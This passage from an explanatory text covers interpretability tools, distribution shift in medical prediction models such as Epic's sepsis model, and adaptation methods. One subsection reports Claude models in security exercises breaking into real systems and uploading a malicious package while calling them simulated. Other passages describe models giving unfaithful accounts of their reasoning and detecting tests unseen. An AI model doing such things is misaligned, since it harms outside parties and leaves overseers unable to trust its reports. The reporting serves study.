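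A list of active features does not show how one led to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore build a replacement model, in which features stand in for part of the original network and feed into later features. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph. Its points are the active features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature contributed to the next. They remove weak connections and group features with similar meanings so that a person can follow the graph.

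Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies here too, because the replacement model imitates the original imperfectly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each graph as a hypothesis and tests it by changing features in the original model. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using 30 million features. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

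### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. They found two parallel calculations in the attribution graph. In the approximate one, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the exact one, which dealt only with the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

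The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The model had explained a correct method that a pupil could learn from, but not the calculation they had traced. An engineer who relied on this explanation to find out why the model got other sums wrong would mistakenly look for errors in carrying.

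Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it had no examples of how to add within its own layers, so it developed a separate method during training. The same could be true of any skill that people describe in writing, including diagnosis.

A chain of thought can also misdescribe a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out steps in which the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the steps led to those instead.

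The model's account held up better in a medical example. Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check. The model answered "visual disturbances" and explained that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but the model's features for it were active and contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

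### How much the tools explain

Nobody has a good figure for the share of a language model's behaviour that these tools can explain. Lindsey and colleagues come closest, estimating that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and even a successful graph captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, which would be far too slow for a doctor with a patient waiting.

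Newer tools produce text instead of graphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to describe activations in ordinary language. The descriptions are much easier to read than graphs, but Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that they can contain false claims. Anyone using them for an audit therefore needs other evidence too.

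*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such tools help predict what a model will do. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code, stating that a function called with 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The code named the two numbers "max" and "min", and the model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

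Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked another AI system to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The system read the conversation with or without one of three tools: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs nearly always included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

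The researchers did not test attribution graphs, and the same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviour that developers had deliberately trained into a model. But to find out whether a particular detail affected an answer, it is still better to change the detail and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended for simpler models. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of their experiments. These models got better at predicting which changes would alter their own behaviour, even in new settings, but training them to explain themselves in their own words gave mixed results.

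Developers have started to use these tools before releasing models. In its system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes trying activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical ways to investigate the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders also helped in the audit before that release. They revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it had detected a test, although it had not written this anywhere. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave differently in real use.

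None of this shows that findings from such a tool have determined whether a model was released. Anthropic said it chose not to make a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. No hospital, bank or court appears to have used these tools to check a language model's decisions. Lindsey and colleagues call their preeclampsia example a proof of concept that uses textbook symptoms, and warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

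## How systems fail when conditions change, and how the change is detected

A hospital can read every curve in a pneumonia model and still not know how accurate it will be for another hospital's patients, or for its own patients in five years. Developers measure accuracy on cases from particular places and years, and a distribution shift can make that figure wrong even if the model stays the same.

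### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the inputs, such as a patient's record on arrival, and y for the outcome, such as whether she has pneumonia. The probability of a particular combination of the two splits up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with those inputs, and P(x | y) is the probability of those inputs for a patient with that outcome. Statisticians classify shifts by which part changes:

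- Input shift (or covariate shift): P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. A hospital begins to admit more elderly patients, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have pneumonia as before.
- Prevalence shift (or label shift): P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. In a bad winter more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray.
- Concept shift: the relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), changes. If a hospital stopped sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, more of them would die, although their records on arrival would look the same as ever.

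A prevalence shift also alters P(y | x), but in a way that anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
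| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |

In symbols, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of alarms that are right is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

A doctor who moves from the first hospital to the second and still trusts the alarms will be wrong about six in seven of the patients they flag. The AUC, the usual measure of a medical model's accuracy, does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common the disease is, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

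### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that raises an alarm when a patient's risk looks high. Epic Systems, which supplies health record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a sepsis model in 2018. The model used a form of logistic regression, which people can usually interpret, but Epic kept it proprietary. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

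*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 12 per cent of the alarms were right, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Picking patients at random would have been right 7 per cent of the time, since that was the share of stays with sepsis.

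Much of the drop in the Epic sepsis model's performance came from a stricter test, although people often cite it as a model that failed when it moved to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. These predict sepsis mainly because a doctor already suspects it, so they are of little use for an early warning.

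Epic replied that a higher alarm threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also make the model miss even more patients, and the AUC would stay at 0.63 because it covers all thresholds. Other hospitals got very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

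In 2022 Epic released a second version, built from boosted trees, which each hospital system can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. It did better than the original everywhere. They compared the sites at whatever score caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases:

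| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Prevalence alone can't explain the differences, because sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which should have made Michigan's alarms more reliable, but they were less reliable. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay, and Michigan had more of the latter.

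Dutta and colleagues found something similar within one organisation. They ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 by the definition of sepsis on which they had trained the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 by two other official definitions. But it was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of patients had gone home from the emergency department, and very few of those had sepsis. So part of the overall figure probably came from distinguishing fairly healthy people from very ill ones, which doctors can do without software.

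By August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied one in chest X-rays. They trained an image network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

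Even at the original hospitals, the higher figure was misleading. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. In Mount Sinai's data, 34 per cent of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against about 1 per cent in the NIH's. A program that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital would therefore have reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

A network can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this for two hospitals, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from each. It could use the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most other parts of an NIH X-ray were also enough to identify its source.

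To test whether pneumonia detectors exploit this, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
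| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. When the hospital strongly predicted pneumonia, the network scored much higher at the original hospitals but did worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The improvement at the original hospitals is clear, but it is unlikely to have come from better recognition of diseased lungs.

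Shortcuts can also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. A test on new patients from the same hospital would not have exposed the shortcut, because it would have worked on them too.

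Testing at another hospital would not reveal some shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network may learn to detect the tube. That works wherever doctors use chest tubes, but the network may miss patients who have not been treated yet, the ones who need a diagnosis.

### A real network taken for a simulation

A language model receives information about its situation along with its task, so it could in principle notice when conditions differ from those in its instructions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models received such information and mostly carried on. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Their instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration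 error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding work, those copies were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

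In July, Anthropic reported that the models apparently attacked because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. This looks more like reaching a conclusion that suited the task than simply misreading the context, and Anthropic calls it biased reasoning.

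Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

These models had instructions to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic's earlier testing had not included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, so the tests before release did not detect the behaviour.

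### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Inputs arrive immediately and outcomes often arrive much later, so most monitoring starts with the inputs. A hospital keeps a sample of the cases on which the system was accurate, collects last month's cases, and compares the two, feature by feature. One common measure, the population stability index, divides a feature into ranges and adds up

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

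where pᵢ is the new share of cases in range i and qᵢ is the old share. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the index is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves a look and anything above 0.25 is a major change.

Checking one feature at a time misses changes in how features combine, and it does not work for pixels. Developers can instead train a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If nothing has changed, this model can do no better than guess. The main weakness of such tests is that they also detect many differences that do no harm. The network that recognised hospitals was in effect a test of this kind, and it would have flagged Indiana's X-rays as different. Yet a pneumonia detector trained only at the NIH did about as well in Indiana (an AUC of 0.725) as on the NIH's own patients (0.750).

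Software can also flag a single unfamiliar case. The model's own confidence is a poor guide, as the altered panda showed. A better method looks at the activations z that the case produces in a late layer of the network, and measures how far they are from those of the training cases:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here μ is the average of the training cases' activations, and Σ describes how much each activation varies and which activations vary together. The software flags any case farther out than, say, 99 per cent of the training cases. A hospital with 1,000 patients a day would then get about ten flags a day even if nothing had changed. A patient can also be typical and still get a wrong prediction. Pneumonia patients with asthma were common in the data, so a test for unusual inputs would not have flagged them.

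### Shifts that only outcomes reveal

A prevalence shift leaves traces in the inputs. In the example of the test with 80 per cent sensitivity, the share of patients who set off an alarm falls from 24 to 11.4 per cent when the prevalence falls from 20 to 2. Someone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the alarm rate r:

p = (r − 0.1) / 0.7.

A hospital can infer from a rising alarm rate that more patients are sick only if the disease still looks the same in the scans. A new scanner may also raise the rate by causing false alarms. The alarm rate alone can't distinguish the two causes, so the hospital has to find out which patients were actually ill.

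Monitoring the inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, because P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, if a hospital changes how it treats patients with asthma after they arrive, their death rate changes but their records on arrival do not. To detect the shift, the hospital has to count deaths, or someone who knows about the new treatment policy has to realise that it affects the model's accuracy.

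Dutta and colleagues checked outcomes by recalculating the AUC for each week of their study, and found no drift in almost six months. Such checks become harder once clinicians see the alarms. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, which then helps the alarm count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not risen after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but they call the influence of alarms on recorded outcomes a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

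### Confidence and conformal prediction

A system that is well calibrated for one population may not be for another. In the alarm example, a system that correctly reports a 67 per cent chance of disease at the first hospital will still report 67 per cent at the second, where the true chance is 14 per cent. Zech and colleagues measured this with the calibration slope, which is how much the actual frequency of disease rises for a given rise in predicted probability, and is ideally 1. A network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH had a slope of 0.047, and one trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai had a slope far above 1.

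Averages can make poor calibration look good when a disease is rare. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5 percentage points at best, but only 2.9 per cent of the patients had sepsis by the definition in question. Giving every patient a risk of 2.9 per cent would have produced no gap, but would have been useless for identifying which patients had sepsis.

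Conformal prediction offers a guarantee in place of a probability. It gives the user a set of possible answers and promises that the set will contain the right one at least, say, 90 per cent of the time. The steps are:

1. Set aside 99 past cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each case an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.
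3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, q.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of 30 per cent or more. A patient with 55 per cent for pneumonia and 35 per cent for heart failure gets both, and her doctor knows that the model has not settled the matter. For n past cases and an error rate α, q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the promise is

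P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(x) is the set. It holds even for a bad model, which simply produces larger sets. The reason is that if the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90.

That argument needs the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, and a shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 98 per cent of healthy patients and 58 per cent of sick ones. If 20 per cent of patients are sick, the average is the promised 90 per cent. If an outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 50 per cent, the average drops to 78 per cent, though neither the model nor the disease has changed. Even before the outbreak, the guarantee may mean little to a sick patient, because it covers only the average.

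### Declining to answer

A system that can't give a reliable answer can abstain and leave the case to a person. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a referral, the system should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right:

p > 1 − (cost of abstaining) / (cost of an error).

The rule requires p to be the true probability of being right. If a system's confidence is too high after a shift, it will answer when it should abstain. This makes the rule least reliable under shift, which is when people most need it.

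Abstaining can also leave out many of the patients a model is meant to identify. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on its second sepsis model in the first hour if a patient's blood count isn't available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

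Language models can decline in words, and they differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly, rather than declining to answer, when it does not answer correctly. In the autumn of 2026 it was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis had found on an earlier set of questions that the rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent with the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so developers can evidently reduce it substantially from one model to the next.

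These questions have fixed answers, and a model that declines to answer when it lacks a fact may still fail to detect that a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data. A model can also easily achieve a low rate by refusing nearly every question. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent.

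## How systems adapt to a new setting

A hospital that learns its patients differ from a model's training data can let the model abstain on doubtful cases, but doctors then lose its help with the patients who are unlike those in the data. Making the model work for these patients requires information about the new setting. Developers can guess in advance what will change. Hospitals can provide how common a disease is among their patients, scans with or without diagnoses, or a few worked examples with each question they give the model.

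### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training examples, so a model can do well by that measure and still fail a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group fares worst:

min over θ, max over g: E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the error on one example, and E_g for the average over group g. If the new setting is only a different mixture of the same groups, the model's average error there can't exceed its average error on the worst group.

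Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO, which trains a network to reduce the error in its worst group. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water so that the background usually matched the bird, which gave the network a shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly, but only 60 per cent in its worst group. Group DRO alone did not reliably fix this, because a large network can memorise every training picture, which leaves no error to reduce in any group. It worked well once the researchers prevented memorisation, for example by stopping the training early.

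| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO stopped early | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 65.7% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

The method requires a group label for every training example, so someone must already suspect the shortcut. A team that had never thought about chest tubes would not have labeled its X-rays for them.

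Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires only that developers know which setting, or environment, each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate it with photographs of cows. If 80 per cent of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90 per cent in another, the link between grass and cows varies, and a model should ignore it. Cows' shapes do not vary in this way. IRM therefore looks for a predictor Φ that no single environment would want to adjust:

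min over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Rₑ is the error in environment e. The second term measures how much rescaling the predictor's output by w would change that error, and λ sets the weight of this term.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict the label at most 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicted it 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 per cent in the test. Ordinary training scored 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent in the test, far worse than guessing. IRM scored 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses a simplified version of the same task to show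 that the practical form of the objective can miss the rule that ignores colour.

### Ordinary training as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that many such methods had looked good only because researchers compared them with carelessly tuned ordinary training. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each with several environments. They tried 20 random settings of each of nine methods on every task and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose settings using data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy in unseen environments, IRM 66.0 and group DRO 65.5. No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average.

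On the coloured digits, IRM averaged 51.8 per cent accuracy over the three environments, against 52.0 for ordinary training. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the hyperparameters using labelled data from the test environment, IRM rose to 70.2 per cent and ordinary training only to 58.5. Relying on colour raises accuracy in the training environments, so accuracy there is a poor guide to which hyperparameters prevent that reliance. IRM is meant to work without data from the new setting, but here it needed some for tuning to outperform ordinary training. This result doesn't contradict the bird experiment, because the researchers there knew the shortcut and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group.

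Specialised methods now beat ordinary training on DomainBed when both start from a large pretrained network. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tested a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images. The network averaged 71.5 per cent on five of the datasets without further training. Ordinary further training lowered this to 65.5, apparently by overwriting useful features, while the best single method, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, raised it to 78.1. But that method scored 84.7 per cent on images that the pretrained network already matched well to their labels and 57.1 per cent on the rest, so much of the gain depends on what pretraining covered. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such benchmarks may be too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data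 contain the test images.

*WILDS* (2020) collects datasets with shifts that arose in practice, such as between hospitals or between wildlife cameras. The datasets were chosen because standard models lose a lot of accuracy on them, so the losses are not typical. Networks trained in the ordinary way still lose a lot of accuracy. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network that detects tumours in lymph-node slides was right 96.6 per cent of the time on new images from the three hospitals that supplied its training data, but 78.7 and 67.3 per cent at two others. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ordinary training has been hard to outperform on WILDS too.

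Models that combine several kinds of sensor also have difficulty with new settings. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks and found that methods designed for new settings usually improved only slightly on ordinary training. The gain was larger for diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, where the best method reached 78.2 per cent and ordinary training 69.9, but a network trained on the new operating conditions reached 99.9. A method that was among the best at recognising actions in kitchens came last on the motors. A factory would therefore learn little from a method's success on other tasks, and would gain far more from collecting its own labelled examples.

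### Correcting for a new frequency

A prevalence shift needs no retraining at all. Anyone who knows the old prevalence π and the new prevalence π′ can convert a calibrated risk q into the correct one:

q′ = q·(π′/π) / [ q·(π′/π) + (1 − q)·(1 − π′)/(1 − π) ].

In the earlier alarm example, 20 per cent of patients at the first hospital had the disease, and an alarm there meant a 67 per cent risk. For the second hospital, where the prevalence was 2 per cent, the top of the fraction is 0.67 × 0.1, or 0.067. The bottom is that same 0.067 plus 0.33 × 0.98/0.8, or 0.41. The corrected risk is therefore 0.067/0.475, or 14 per cent, which matches the true risk at the second hospital. The same correction lowers a risk of 95 per cent to 61 per cent.

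The correction adjusts the reported risk but doesn't improve how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones, because it leaves their ranking by risk unchanged. It can also go wrong if the hospital infers the new prevalence from the alarm rate. Suppose a new scanner raises the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged from 10 to 12 per cent, and nobody notices. The alarm rate is then 13.4 per cent, from which the hospital would infer a prevalence of 4.8 per cent instead of the true 2 per cent. It would tell doctors that a flagged patient has a 29 per cent risk of being sick, when the true risk is 12 per cent.

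For an input shift, developers can retrain the model and give each training example the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Developers can adapt a model to a new group of patients by reweighting the original training data to match that group and retraining the model. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30 to 50 per cent, each older patient in the training data counts 1.67 times and each younger one 0.71 times. Reweighting requires records of the new patients, though not their diagnoses, and the original training data, which a hospital that bought its model may not have. It cannot help with a group that is missing from the training data. If children made up 1 per cent of the old patients and make up 20 per cent of the new ones, each child counts 20 times, and a few unusual children can distort the model.

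In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reweight whole classifiers rather than individual examples. They train one classifier for each original setting and store a summary of how its images look. When unlabelled images arrive from a new setting, the software measures their distance dₑ from each stored summary. It then averages the classifiers from the nearest settings, with weights proportional to exp(−dₑ/τ), where τ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. They report better accuracy on satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS. The method assumes that settings that look alike follow similar rules. This assumption would fail for two hospitals that use the same scanner but treat asthma differently, because the images could not show the difference in treatment.

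*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2022 comparison across ten datasets, in which Sagawa and others found that methods using unlabelled data often failed to improve on strong standard training.

### Adjusting the network to incoming data

In test-time adaptation, the model itself changes as new inputs arrive, without anyone telling it the right answers. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the best-known method:

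1. Take a batch of new images, for example 64.
2. Inside the network, normalisation layers rescale the activations using averages and spreads stored from training. Replace these with the averages and spreads of the new batch.
3. Run the network and calculate the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_c · log p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the network is certain.
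4. Adjust the scale and offset that follow each normalisation, in the direction that lowers the average entropy. These make up less than 1 per cent of the network's numbers.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Tent is based on the idea that confident predictions are more often right, so making the network more confident should make it more accurate. On photographs with added fog, blur and noise, Tent reduced the error to 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 for replacing the averages and spreads alone. On a set of smaller corrupted images, the replacement alone cut the error from 40.8 to 17.3 per cent and the whole method cut it to 14.3, so most of the gain came from the replacement, which does not push the network towards confidence. When a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

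A network can also reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to everything with complete certainty. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, observed this collapse in a tumour detector trained at one hospital and adapted to others:

| | Images with a tumour | Predicted before adapting | Predicted after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
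| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

At both hospitals, differences in staining and equipment had moved some tumour images to the normal side of the network's decision boundary. Minimising entropy pushes images away from the boundary in groups. At Hospital 5, the network missed more than two thirds of the tumours before adaptation, and adaptation moved the rest to the normal side too. Similarly, a network classifying foggy photographs labelled 25.5 per cent of them "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3 per cent after. A hospital without diagnoses to check the predictions against could not tell from rising confidence whether adaptation had helped, because confidence would rise either way.

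Averages hide these failures. Tent raised average accuracy across all pairs of hospitals from 87.4 to 87.9 per cent, but on a substantial fraction of pairs, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

Researchers have proposed many safeguards. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) skips images on which the network is very unsure, because they produce large and misleading adjustments. *ZeroSiam* (2025) finds that a network can also lower entropy by inflating all its scores, without predicting better, and alters the network to discourage this. Nielen and colleagues weight each image in inverse proportion to how often the network predicts its class, which keeps a dominant class from taking over the predictions. This raised the average over the hospitals to 96.5 per cent and eliminated the collapses. But half of their images contained tumours. In a screening programme where 2 per cent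 do, correct predictions are also heavily skewed, so a method that counteracts skew might create false alarms. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of class frequencies can become less accurate when the incoming data are unbalanced between classes.

*CAMA* (2026) offers a theoretical guarantee against collapse for models that match images with text, and it outperformed earlier methods in all but one of the combinations of model and benchmark tested. Someone still has to choose settings such as the size of each adjustment. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found that methods for choosing them without labels were unreliable, and that using a tiny set of labelled cases worked better. A hospital that wants to adapt safely may therefore still have to diagnose some of the new scans, which it could also use to check whether adapting had helped.

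### Learning without forgetting

With enough labelled cases, developers can simply train the model further. The risk is catastrophic forgetting, because the training changes numbers that the old task also depends on. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which makes the important numbers harder to change:

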